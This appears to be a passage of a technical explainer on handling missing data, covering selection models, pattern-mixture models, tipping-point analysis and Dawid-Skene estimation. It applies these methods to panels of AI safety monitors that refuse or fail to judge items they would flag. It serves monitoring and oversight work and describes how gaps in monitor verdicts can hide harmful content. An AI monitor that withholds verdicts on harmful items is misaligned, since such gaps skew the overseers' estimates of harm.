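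Diggle and Kenward's own data show how fragile the model's results can be. Researchers planned to record the milk yields of 107 cows in two consecutive years, but 27 cows developed mastitis, an udder infection, and had no usable yield in the second. Fitting the model gave strong evidence that whether a yield was missing depended on what it would have been. *The Diggle-Kenward model for dropout* (Molenberghs and Verbeke, 2006) recounts that in 1998 Kenward removed two cows with anomalous yields and the evidence disappeared. It also disappeared when he kept all the cows but replaced the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme values. A few unusual transcripts could also change an operator's conclusions about a monitor.

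### Reviewers who skip more than others

Shared-parameter models suit a log that forms a table of reviewers by items. They grew partly out of school testing, where pupils leave questions blank. Most international studies count these blanks as missing or wrong, according to *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, a report from the testing organisation ETS. Holman and Glas modelled the blanks alongside the answers in their 2005 paper, *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*.

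For a panel, reviewer *i* has two hidden traits, a tendency to flag, $\theta_i$, and a willingness to answer, $\xi_i$. With Λ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), one version is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1\mid\theta_i)=\Lambda\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),\qquad P(R_{ij}=1\mid\xi_i)=\Lambda(\xi_i-c_j)$$

Item *j* has a threshold for a flag, $b_j$, a number $a_j$ for how sharply it separates strict reviewers from lenient ones, and a number $c_j$ for how hard it is to get an answer on it. The two traits follow a bivariate normal distribution *g* with correlation *r*, and the likelihood averages over them because the operator can't observe either:

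$$L=\prod_i\iint\Big[\prod_jP(R_{ij}\mid\xi)\Big]\Big[\prod_{j:\,R_{ij}=1}P(Y_{ij}\mid\theta)\Big]g(\theta,\xi;r)\,d\theta\,d\xi$$

The fit estimates the three numbers for each item and the distribution of the traits. If *r* is strongly negative, reviewers who skip a lot also flag a lot. The model will then rate a reviewer with three passes and 30 gaps as stricter than the three passes alone would suggest. The gaps add little for a reviewer with hundreds of verdicts, because those verdicts already show how strict the reviewer is. Rosas and colleagues' model of legislators uses the same idea.

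Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, simulated test data with nonignorable gaps. Ignoring the cause of the gaps significantly increased the errors, and modelling it removed most of this increase. Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, in *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, added recorded features to this type of model.

These results may not carry over to a monitor that refuses the items it would flag. In the shared-parameter model, once the two traits are fixed, whether a reviewer answers an item is independent of the verdict on that item. If a rater answers 50 items, flagging 15, and skips 50 similar ones, the model will estimate a flag rate of roughly 30% on the skipped items, even if the rater skipped them because they deserved a flag. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* distinguishes skipping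 that depends on the answer, on the hidden propensity, or on both, and warns that users may overestimate how well such methods perform.

A panel of AI monitors is also too small for a model that assigns traits to reviewers, because five monitors provide only five points from which to estimate a correlation. It makes more sense to assign the traits to items. Each of 10,000 items would have a tendency to draw flags and a tendency to draw refusals, and other monitors' verdicts on the refused items would help to estimate the correlation between the two. Those verdicts are evidence, but inferring from them what the refusing monitor would have decided still requires an assumption.

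### What the correction rests on

The main objection to selection models is that their results often depend mostly on the assumed distribution. In Heckman's second step, the regression has to separate the direct effect of the features from the effect of λ. If the same features appear in both equations, only the curvature of λ distinguishes the two effects, and λ is almost a straight line over much of its range.

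With a single yes-or-no feature, such as the weapons label, λ takes only two values, so no regression can separate its effect from the label's. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) notes that Heckman's model then fails even if the errors really are normal. In theory, the model can work with a feature that takes many values, such as length, but only because the relationship between λ and that feature is curved.

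Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, surveyed simulation studies and concluded that when λ and the features overlap heavily, an ordinary regression on the answered cases is the most robust of the simple methods, so it may be better to leave out the λ correction. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found that when the errors aren't normal, maximum likelihood can wrongly indicate severe selection bias.

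The usual remedy is to find an exclusion restriction, which is a variable that affects whether the reviewer answers but not the verdict. It appears in *w* but not in *x*, so the chance of an answer can vary while the verdicts reviewers would give stay the same. If the returned scores then change, selection must be the cause.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much an exclusion variable helps. He generated data from a known curve with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and made the chance of observing a point depend on an unrecorded factor that had a 0.9 correlation with the noise. In the regions with few observations, the two-step method had an average bias of 0.002 with an exclusion variable and 0.778 without one. Weighting had a bias of 0.678 even when it used the exact selection probabilities and the exclusion variable was present.

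Without the exclusion variable, the maximum likelihood version estimated the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9. Its nominal 90% intervals still contained the truth 84.7% of the time, but only because they were wide. An analyst who checked only their coverage would have thought the correction had nearly worked.

Some recent theory needs neither an exclusion variable nor a normal distribution. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) and *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) instead require the chance of selection to depend on the features in a sufficiently nonlinear way. This can recover the effect of each feature, such as how much a topic raises the score, but the overall level is harder to recover. McGovern and colleagues explain that methods that don't assume a distribution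 usually need "identification at infinity" to find that level, which means relying on cases that are almost certain to be observed. A monitor may have no such cases on its most sensitive topics.

### Is server load a good exclusion variable?

Server load looks like a natural candidate. A busy server returns fewer verdicts, and how busy it is should have no bearing on whether an item is harmful. In an invented log, a reviewer who makes no mistakes receives 200 sensitive items in quiet hours and 200 in busy ones:

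| | Flags | Passes | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Busy hours | 10 | 40 | 150 |

Suppose κ and the share of harmful items are the same in both periods. If κ were 1, the quiet hours would contain about 67 harmful items and the busy hours 40, which contradicts the assumption of equal shares. If κ were 12, the figures would be about 109 and 123. They agree only if κ is 6, at 100 each, so half of the sensitive items are harmful. The log now contains four numbers for four unknowns, and the operator has estimated κ without seeing any of the missing verdicts.

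This works only if both assumptions hold. Harmful activity might be more common in busy hours, for example because more agents are running. If 60% of the busy-hour items were harmful and the reviewer's answer rates were unchanged, the log would contain 12 flags, 32 passes and 156 gaps for that period. The calculation would then give a κ of about 2.1 and a harmful share of 41%, when the true share across both periods is 55%. Assigning items to quiet or busy hours at random would prevent this error.

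Server load can also change what the verdict would be, if the operator switches to a smaller model or allows less reasoning when the server is busy.

The assumption about κ is easier to overlook. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) states it generally: the extra variable must not affect the outcome or the dependence between outcome and selection. Ordinary timeouts violate this assumption. Suppose the reviewer refuses exactly as in the quiet hours, but a busy server also drops half of all calls at random. The busy-hour log would then contain 20 flags, 40 passes and 140 gaps. One third of the returned verdicts are flags in both periods, so the calculation gives κ = 1 and a harmful share of 33%. The operator would conclude that the verdicts were missing at random, although the true share is 50% and the reviewer had been refusing harmful items in both periods.

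A useful exclusion variable has to change whether the reviewer answers the items it is inclined to refuse. A random timeout only removes some verdicts that would have come back, so it gives no information about the refused items. Rewording the instruction can change whether the reviewer answers, as *JudgeSense* points out, but it may change the verdict too. For a provider's filter, a strictness setting that the operator varies at random between calls is a better candidate, if the provider allows it. If the loosest setting lets every item through and the model answers them all, the flag rate can be measured directly from the items that got that setting, without a selection model.

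### Evidence from HIV surveys

Some of the most thorough applied tests of selection models use household surveys that offer HIV testing. People who know or suspect that they are HIV-positive may decline the test, much as a monitor may refuse to judge content it would flag. Researchers often use the interviewer's identity as the exclusion variable, because some interviewers are better at persuading people to take the test but can't affect anyone's HIV status.

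Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, repeated an earlier analysis of Zambian men and got almost the same result, with the selection model raising estimated prevalence from 12.3% to 20.1%. The correction isn't always large; for Zimbabwean men, it raised the estimate only from 14.8% to 15.1%.

Lesotho's surveys of 2004 and 2009 allowed a partial check of the model. The response rate among men rose from 71% to 88%, yet measured prevalence stayed at about 19%. Non-response had therefore probably caused little bias in 2004, and the model lowered that year's estimate only slightly, from 18.9% to 18.6%. The check isn't conclusive, because true prevalence could have changed in five years.

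McGovern and colleagues used an exclusion variable that directly affected people's willingness to take part. In a rural area of South Africa, interviewers offered some households a 50-rand food voucher during the last ten weeks of a survey. Among women, 58% of those who received a voucher agreed to an HIV test, compared with 42% of the others, and HIV prevalence among those tested was higher in the voucher group. One would expect this if the people persuaded by the voucher were more often HIV-positive than those who would have tested anyway.

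Estimated prevalence among women was 28% with imputation and 37% with the preferred selection model (95% interval 33% to 41%). Using only the voucher or only the interviewers gave similar estimates. For men, the interval was wide enough to be consistent with no bias. The voucher was not assigned at random either, because it depended on the date, but recipients otherwise resembled non-recipients interviewed in the same month.

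The assumed distribution can still change the estimate a lot. Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, studied seven African countries and tried 19 copulas, which are different ways of linking the two errors. For Tanzanian men, weighting gave an HIV prevalence of 3.8%. Some copulas gave 4% to 5% and others 6% to 8%, and the best-fitting one gave 7.9%. A prevalence of 7.9% would mean about a third of the men who declined were HIV-positive.

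The higher figure is open to doubt. If refusers are much more likely to be positive, interviewers who persuade more people to be tested should find more HIV. Palma and colleagues found a significant association of this kind in Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but not in Tanzania, so much of the Tanzanian correction may come from the shape of the copula. They also warn that interviewer identity is not a valid exclusion variable if managers send their best interviewers to difficult areas. A panel that sends its hardest items to its most reliable monitor would have the same problem.

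Nobody tested the people who refused, so these studies can't show whether the corrected figures were right. An operator may be able to do better by having people label a random sample of the refused items, which would at least give an estimate of how many were harmful.

### Selection models in AI evaluation

Howe also applied Heckman's model, without an exclusion variable, to public tables of AI benchmark results, where developers choose which results to report. In eight of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine it. The estimates from the other five fits included 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe offers these results as a warning and suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible exclusion variables.

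Other recent work uses hidden traits without fully modelling the gaps. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) estimates each AI system's ability only from observed results, and warns that the estimates may still be biased if whether a result is missing depends on what it would have been. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates such gaps by hiding incorrect answers, partly to imitate safety refusals, and reports that its method largely preserved the rankings. An accurate ranking is enough to choose between models, but not to estimate a flag rate.

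User feedback has a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may still not copy a response, and that some responses are more likely than others to prompt any visible action. Treating all missing feedback as disapproval would therefore penalise responses that people had no reason to copy.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the need for a selection model by choosing at random which human labels to request. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge labels every item and people label a random subset, so the missing human labels are missing completely at random. This approach doesn't work for a monitor's refusals, because the evaluator doesn't control which items the monitor refuses.

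## Pattern-mixture models: describing the missing group directly

A selection model describes how the would-be verdict affects the chance of an answer. A pattern-mixture model factors the same joint distribution the other way round. It splits the cases by whether a verdict came back and gives each group its own distribution of verdicts:

$$f(Y,R\mid X)=f(Y\mid R,X)\;P(R\mid X)$$

An analyst can use the log to estimate how often the reviewer answers each kind of item, P(*R* = 1 | *X*), and how the returned verdicts are distributed, f(*Y* | *R* = 1, *X*). The log has no data on f(*Y* | *R* = 0, *X*), the distribution of the missing verdicts, so the analyst has to assume one.

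The statistician Roderick Little developed this approach in a 1993 paper on multivariate incomplete data. According to *Monotone missing data and pattern-mixture models* (Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues, 1998), Little considered it more honest than selection modelling because it separates the quantities that the data can inform from those they can't. Heckman's model can give an estimate of ρ even when the data hardly determine it, whereas a pattern-mixture model keeps the gap in the evidence visible until the analyst fills it.

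### Borrowing from other patterns

A single reviewer produces only two patterns, answered and missing, but a panel produces more. Suppose that four monitors, A to D, check each item in turn, and that the run stops as soon as one of them fails. Some items then have all four verdicts, some lack D's, and some lack both C's and D's. In an invented log, A and B both flagged these 350 items:

| Pattern | Items | Flagged by C |
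|---|---|---|
| All four answered | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| D missing | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| C and D missing | 50 | unknown |

Little proposed identifying restrictions, which set an unknown distribution equal to one that the analyst can estimate from other patterns. Thijs, Molenberghs and colleagues (2002), in *Strategies to fit pattern-mixture models*, compare three of them:

- The complete-case restriction borrows from the items with no gaps. C would have flagged 60% of the last 50 items, or 30.
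- The neighbouring-case restriction borrows from the nearest pattern in which C answered, here the items that lack only D's verdict. C would have flagged 90%, or 45.
- The available-case restriction pools every item on which C answered. C flagged 210 of those 300, so it would have flagged 70% of the last 50, or 35.

All three restrictions then predict D's verdicts from the complete items, since D answered no others. They are special cases of one formula, in which *a* and *b* are the verdicts from A and B, and *c* is C's:

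$$f(c\mid a,b,\text{C and D missing})=\omega\,f(c\mid a,b,\text{D missing})+(1-\omega)\,f(c\mid a,b,\text{none missing})$$

The weight ω is 0 for the complete-case restriction and 1 for the neighbouring-case restriction. For the available-case restriction it is one-third here, because a third of the items that C answered lack only D's verdict. An analyst can also try other weights.

*Nonparametric Pattern-Mixture Models for Inference with Missing Data* (2019) points out that every such restriction leaves the distribution of the observed data unchanged, so any difference between the results comes entirely from the restrictions. The analyst can't choose between them from the log alone and needs an argument about why runs stop. In this log, C flagged far more of the items on which D went on to fail than of the others. If a provider is cutting off runs with dangerous content, 45 is the most believable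 of the three figures, and it may still be too low.

Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues proved that when data are missing only because a sequence stops early, the available-case restriction is the same assumption as missing at random (MAR). MAR is therefore as untestable as the other two restrictions. They say analysts who use selection models often overlook this.

The proof doesn't cover items that one monitor skips but later monitors still judge, such as an item missing only C's verdict. For such gaps, the paper gives an example in which MAR data satisfy the available-case restriction only if they are also missing completely at random. Monitors that run side by side produce many of these gaps. Ten monitors can produce 1,024 patterns of missing verdicts, most of which will be too rare to estimate anything from.

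Thijs and colleagues applied the three restrictions to quality-of-life scores from a breast cancer trial comparing the drugs vorozole and megestrol acetate. Patients left mainly because they relapsed or died. The test for a difference between the drugs gave a p-value of 0.76 with the complete-case restriction, 0.94 with the neighbouring-case restriction and 0.049 with the available-case restriction. An analyst who tested only under MAR would have reported a significant difference. The researchers doubted the complete-case restriction because it assumes that patients who left early would have fared like those with the best prognosis. Similarly, an item that made two monitors fail may be a poor match for one that all four answered.

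### Shifting the observed rate

Instead of copying the distribution from another group exactly, an analyst can copy it and shift it. Take one kind of item, with answer rate π and flag rate μ₁ among the returned verdicts. If the missing verdicts have a flag rate of μ₁ + δ, the overall rate is

$$E[Y]=\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)(\mu_1+\delta)=\mu_1+(1-\pi)\,\delta$$

The number δ is a sensitivity parameter. Nobody can estimate it from the log, so the analyst calculates the result for several values of δ. Setting δ to zero gives the MAR estimate.

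In the thousand-item log, the reviewer returned 20 flags and 60 passes on sensitive items and left 120 gaps. Suppose that the ordinary items, 40 of which are harmful, are still MAR. The total number of harmful items is then 20 + 120 × (0.25 + δ) + 40, and the overall rate is 9% plus 0.12 times δ:

| δ for sensitive items (percentage points) | Harmful share of the 120 gaps | Harmful share of all 1,000 items |
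|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 9.0% |
| +8.3 | 33% | 10.0% |
| +25 | 50% | 12.0% |
| +41.7 | 67% | 14.0% |

The true rate of 14% corresponds to a δ of about +42 points.

A shift in percentage points is easy to understand, but the same shift can't apply to every topic, because adding 42 points to a 70% flag rate would give 112%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) suggests shifting the logarithm of the odds, which always gives a rate between 0 and 100%. The ratio of the odds among missing cases to the odds among observed ones is the κ of the odds-ratio correction. White, Carpenter and Horton (2017), in *A mean score method for sensitivity analysis*, call it the informative missing odds ratio.

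The value of δ can also vary with the cause of the gap. White, Carpenter and Horton suggest that a trial might use zero for patients who were lost to follow-up and another value for those who refused. An operator who logs the causes of gaps can likewise use different values for timeouts and refusals.

### Finding the tipping point

Suppose the operator must act if at least 10% of the items are harmful. At δ = 0 the estimate is 9.0%, so no action is needed. The estimate reaches 10% at the tipping point, δ = 8.3 points, and any larger value reverses the decision. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the exact value of δ, only whether it is likely to be above or below about +8.

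The tipping point here is low, corresponding to a reviewer with a fairly mild reluctance who answers 33% of the harmful sensitive items and 43% of the harmless ones. If 30 of the 120 gaps were timeouts with a δ of zero, the tipping point for the other 90 would rise only to about +11 points.

When the operator can't tell from the log which gaps are harmless failures and which are refusals, they can fix δ and find the share of refusals that would change the decision. If refused items are harmful 40 percentage points more often than answered ones, 25 refusals among the 120 gaps are enough to change it. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes the general method, which is to fix all the sensitivity parameters except one and solve for the value at which the conclusion changes.

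The 40 missing verdicts on ordinary items may need their own δ. The overall rate then reaches 10% when three times the sensitive δ plus the ordinary δ equals 25 points. Shifts of 5 points for sensitive items and 10 points for ordinary items would together change the decision, though neither would alone. The evoke and evoke+ trials in Alzheimer's disease included two-way tipping-point analyses of this kind, according to *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*.

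Random error creates a second, stricter tipping point. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* works through a simulated comparison of treatments using patient-reported scores. The estimated benefit disappeared at a δ of 7.2 points, but its 95% confidence interval included zero from 4.7 points onwards. In the thousand-item log, the 95% interval at δ = 0 runs from about 7.5% to 10.5%. To be confident that the rate was below 10%, an operator would have to believe that δ was below about −4 points, meaning that the reviewer had skipped mostly harmless items.

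### Where a plausible range comes from

A tipping point is useful only if the operator has some idea of which values of δ are realistic. Expert opinion is one source. In *Eliciting and using expert opinions about informatively missing outcome data* (2004), Ian White describes a questionnaire for QUATRO, a schizophrenia trial. Before the trial collected its data, staff at its four centres distributed 100 points among nine possible answers, from "non-responders worse by 13 or more" to "better by 13 or more" on a quality-of-life scale with a standard deviation of 10. The pooled answers had a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2, so the staff expected the missing patients to be somewhat worse off but were far from sure.

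White used a similar questionnaire for a trial in which the *British Medical Journal* tested whether training peer reviewers improved their reviews. The journal scored the reviews from 1 to 5. In the group that received a self-teaching package, 28% did not return the review used to measure the result, compared with 6% of the untrained group. About 20 of the journal's staff, who had not seen the results, expected the missing reviews to score, on average, 0.21 points lower than the returned ones.

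Cro, Carpenter and Kenward (2018), in *Information-anchored sensitivity analysis*, reanalysed the trial. They also found that a disproportionate number of the self-taught reviewers who returned nothing had written poor reviews at the start. These are their estimates of the benefit of self-teaching:

| Assumption about the missing reviews in the self-taught group | Benefit | Standard error | p-value |
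|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random, given the earlier review | 0.237 | 0.070 | 0.001 |
| As good as if the reviewer had no training | 0.172 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Lower by exactly 0.21 points | 0.189 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Lower by 0.21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46 | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.145 |

The benefit remains statistically significant with a fixed shift (δ) of −0.21. By linear extrapolation, it would lose significance at a δ of about −0.4 and disappear at about −1. A shift of −1 is hard to believe, because the returned scores had a standard deviation of only 0.64. But about a third of the distribution fitted to the experts' answers lies below −0.4, so the journal's own staff thought it quite possible that the shift was large enough to make the benefit non-significant.

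Statisticians disagree about what to do with that uncertainty. Cro and colleagues calculate that using the whole range of expert opinion discards 70% of the information, in addition to what was lost with the missing reviews. They recommend starting with fixed values of δ, so that the extra assumption neither adds nor removes information. White prefers to include the whole range because doing so changes the headline figure. *Eliciting and using expert opinions about dropout bias in randomized controlled trials* (White, Carpenter and colleagues, 2007), a later paper on the same trial, calls the result truly conservative. For a panel, a table of fixed values is easier to check, but if the operator doesn't know δ, the small standard errors in the table are misleading when read one row at a time.

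Experts can also disagree widely, and many may not reply or give usable answers. QUATRO's questionnaire asked how closely δ in the treated group should match δ in the control group. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the four centres answered 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1. For POPPI, a trial of psychological support in intensive care, researchers approached 113 experts and got 68 replies, according to *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses*. They classed 59 of these as usable and only 23 as high-confidence.

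One QUATRO centre asked White why it should guess about the missing data instead of collecting them, and then wrote a short questionnaire for the patients' caregivers. A panel's operator can often collect missing data too. Suppose people label a random 30 of the 120 unanswered sensitive items and find 20 harmful. The 95% interval for the harmful share is then roughly 50% to 80%, which puts δ between about +25 and +55 points. That range is wide, but δ almost certainly exceeds +8.

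If nobody can label the refused items, the operator can compare the tipping point with differences measured from the log. *A pragmatic workflow* made this kind of comparison for its tipping point of 7.2 points. Patients who responded differed from those who didn't by the equivalent of 4 to 6 points on recorded characteristics, so a further hidden difference of 7.2 was at the edge of what seemed plausible. For a monitor, the operator can similarly use the flag rate on items that it answered only after several attempts. This may understate δ, since the items it never answered could be more extreme.

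### One table, two ways to read it

In the thousand-item example, the selection model and the pattern-mixture model describe the same 200 sensitive items:

| | Answered | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless | 60 | 40 |

A selection model uses the table's row percentages (the reviewer answered 20% of the harmful items and 60% of the harmless ones). A pattern-mixture model uses the column percentages (25% of the answered items and 67% of the missing ones were harmful). Either pair, together with the 40% overall answer rate, is enough to reconstruct the whole table.

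White, Carpenter and Horton find the parameters of pattern-mixture models easier to interpret than those of selection models, and the National Research Council agrees that they appeal more directly to intuition. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives an example of a selection-model assumption: each fall of 0.1 in quality of life doubles the chance that the value is missing. The corresponding pattern-mixture assumption would be that patients with missing values have a quality of life 0.1 lower than similar patients with recorded values.

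Advocates of pattern-mixture models also point out that the fit to the observed data can stay the same for every value of δ, so the analyst has to check it only once. With a selection model, the analyst has to repeat the check for each assumed value. Thijs and colleagues see it as an advantage that the data can't identify a pattern-mixture model, because analysts then have to think about their assumptions.

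Selection models give the distribution for all items together, which is usually what the operator wants, whereas a pattern-mixture model has to average over the patterns to get it. The National Research Council adds that a selection model can easily include many recorded features of different types, but that its weights can produce large standard errors.

White, Carpenter and Horton also report a more technical argument that Scharfstein and co-workers made in 2003. An analyst's beliefs about the sensitivity parameter should ideally not depend on the other quantities in the model, and this is more plausible for a selection model than for a pattern-mixture model. For example, a δ measured in percentage points can be as high as +75 if the observed flag rate is 25%, but no higher than +10 if the observed rate is 90%. An expert who chose a range for δ before seeing the flag rate might have to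 change it afterwards.

Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues see little use in a purely philosophical debate between advocates of selection and pattern-mixture models, and would choose the model to suit the research question. For AI monitors, the choice may depend instead on the available evidence. Running a monitor on test items already known to be harmful or harmless shows how often it answers each kind, which is what a selection model needs. Labelling the items it refused in real use gives δ directly. An operator who can do both can check whether the two results agree. If they don't, the test items probably differ from the real ones.

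### What clinical-trial guidance offers a panel

The National Research Council's 2010 report called for sensitivity analysis of missing data to be "a mandatory component of reporting" in clinical trials. It described three ways to reach a decision from such an analysis but acknowledged that there was no scientific consensus on which to use. Investigators can report the lowest and highest results over the plausible range of δ, average over that range if they have reliable information about it, or treat a result as equivocal if a plausible δ would overturn it. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, written for a trial of speech therapies for aphasia, commits the researchers in advance to the third approach.

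The 2019 international guideline ICH E9(R1), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued as nonbinding guidance in 2021, advises trial sponsors to document their statistical assumptions and specify sensitivity analyses in advance. It gives tipping-point analysis as an example. It recommends a structured approach because changing several assumptions at once can hide which of them caused a difference. It also suggests planning how to record the reasons for missing data.

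All of this transfers easily to a panel. Before opening the month's log, an operator can write down the threshold for action and a plausible range of δ for each type of gap, and later publish the tipping point next to the flag rate. An operator who set the range afterwards could too easily choose one that stops just short of the tipping point.

ICH E9(R1) also separates values that are missing from values that don't exist. A dead patient has no quality-of-life score to estimate. Similarly, if a judge answers "N/A" because an item is unreadable, there may be no would-be verdict to apply a δ to. The distinction isn't always clear, even in medicine. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues asked for official clarification in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* in December 2025, partly because practitioners still disagreed about how to classify a result lost through a mishandled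 laboratory sample.

Trials compare two groups, so biases in the two can partly cancel. If a share *a*₁ of outcomes is missing in one group and *a*₀ in the other, the estimated difference changes by *a*₁δ₁ − *a*₀δ₀, which is zero when the shares and the shifts are equal. The same formula applies to a comparison of two AI agents. Suppose a monitor flags 6% of agent A's answered items and 4% of agent B's, with 5% of A's verdicts missing and 15% of B's. If δ is the same for both, A looks worse when δ is below 20 points, and B looks worse when it is above. An operator who compares a single flag rate with a fixed threshold has no second group to offset the error.

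The guidance also relies on clinical experience, and nobody has comparable experience with a new monitor. About three-quarters of POPPI's usable experts had spent more than ten years in their current role. But a refused item usually stays in the log, where a person or another model can still judge it, whereas a trial can't go back and measure how a patient felt on the day of a missed appointment.

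## Counting a missing verdict as evidence

Selection models and pattern-mixture models both estimate what the missing reviewers would have answered. An operator who only wants to know whether an item is harmful can skip that step and treat a missing verdict as an outcome in its own right, like a flag or a pass. If a monitor fails to return a verdict more often on harmful items than on harmless ones, each missing verdict raises the probability that the item is harmful.

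The strength of that evidence is the gap's likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{missing}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{missing}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Both probabilities depend on the item's true state, *T*, and don't involve the would-be verdict, *Y*, so an operator with enough labelled items can measure them without knowing what the monitor would have answered.

Flags and passes have likelihood ratios too, and Bayes' rule multiplies them all together. If $o_j$ is the outcome from monitor *j* (flag, pass or missing), then

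$$\frac{P(T=1\mid o_1,\dots,o_k)}{P(T=0\mid o_1,\dots,o_k)}=\frac{P(T=1)}{P(T=0)}\times\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(o_j\mid T=1)}{P(o_j\mid T=0)}$$

This product is correct only if the monitors' outcomes are independent once the item's true state is fixed.

### Two gaps that reverse a decision

In the earlier example, each of five monitors would flag 70% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, but half of the flags and a twentieth of the passes go missing. That gives three possible outcomes per monitor:

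| | Flag | Pass | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | 35% | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Harmless item | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 7 | 1/3 | 3.8 |

Suppose that 10% of items are harmful, and that on one item the panel returns one flag, two passes and two gaps. The prior odds of harm are 1 to 9. The flag multiplies them by 7 and the two passes divide them by 9, which leaves odds of 0.086, or a probability of 8%. Most of the available votes are also passes. But each gap multiplies the odds by 0.365/0.095, or about 3.8. Together, the two gaps raise the odds to 1.28 and the probability of harm to 56%.

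If gaps were equally common on harmful and harmless items, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 8%. An operator who drops missing verdicts implicitly assumes this about every monitor. The ratio can also be below 1. For example, if the monitors lost half of their passes and a twentieth of their flags, the ratio would be 0.41 and the two gaps would lower the probability to 1.4%.

In this example, a missing verdict can't be stronger evidence of harm than a flag, because whether a verdict goes missing depends only on whether it would have been a flag or a pass. This limit doesn't apply to a provider's filter that reacts directly to the content. If the filter blocked 20% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones, a block would have a likelihood ratio of 20.

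Counting missing verdicts as evidence recovers most of the detection the panel lost. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeds 50%, the panel catches 82% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1.8% of harmless ones. It would catch only 43% at the same threshold if the operator ignored the missing verdicts. The complete panel would catch 84% and wrongly flag 0.9% of harmless items. These figures assume that the operator knows every rate in the table exactly.

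Real panels often give a non-answer too little weight or too much. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three AI judges that decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. On one fact-checking dataset, the panel wrongly took a side in 27 cases where the evidence conflicted. In 13 of them, two judges had outvoted a third that declined to take a side. Under a stricter rule, the panel took a side only if no judge reported a conflict. It then recognised 89% of the conflicting cases, but was only 67% accurate on claims with a clear answer, compared with 78% for the paper's direct method. Weighting a non-answer by its likelihood ratio is a compromise between letting the other judges outvote it and treating it as a veto.

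Another option is to discard any item with a missing verdict. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used five judges to label whether patients were eligible for clinical trials, and left the label undefined if any judge gave an indecisive or unreadable answer or returned an error. This is a reasonable way to collect clean test cases if missing verdicts have little to do with the correct label. In the five-monitor example, the same rule would keep 61% of the harmless items but only 10% of the harmful ones, reducing the share of harmful items from 10% to under 2%.

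### Dawid and Skene's model, with one more column

Few operators know their monitors' error rates in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate such rates from the answers alone. They developed it for cases where several records of a patient's response might disagree. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes their model as one of the most influential in crowdsourcing.

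The model assigns each reviewer a confusion matrix, a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer for each true state. For a monitor that always answers, this is the table above without its last column. Because the true states are unknown, Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the states and estimating the tables.

Extending the model to gaps is simple: "missing" becomes a third possible answer. Let π be the share of harmful items and $p_j(o\mid t)$ the chance that monitor *j* produces outcome *o* when the true state is *t*. The analyst starts with rough guesses for these numbers and then repeats two steps:

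1. For each item *i*, compute the probability of harm, $\gamma_i$, from the current guesses:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\pi\prod_jp_j(o_{ij}\mid1)}{\pi\prod_jp_j(o_{ij}\mid1)+(1-\pi)\prod_jp_j(o_{ij}\mid0)}$$

2. Update the guesses, counting each item as partly harmful and partly harmless:

$$\pi=\frac1n\sum_i\gamma_i,\qquad p_j(o\mid1)=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i\,\mathbb 1[o_{ij}=o]}{\sum_i\gamma_i}$$

The harmless row uses $1-\gamma_i$ in place of $\gamma_i$. If a monitor gives no verdict on an item with a 56% probability of harm, that item adds 0.56 of a missing verdict to the monitor's harmful row and 0.44 to its harmless row. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The final π also estimates the share of harmful items, so the method works for questions about rates as well as single items.

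The standard version has no "missing" column. In the formulas in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013), the product for each item covers only the annotators who labelled it, so an absent annotator has no effect on the result. This is right for most crowdsourcing projects, which send each item to a few workers because paying everyone to label everything would cost too much. If a "missing" column is added, it should exclude workers who weren't asked to label the item.

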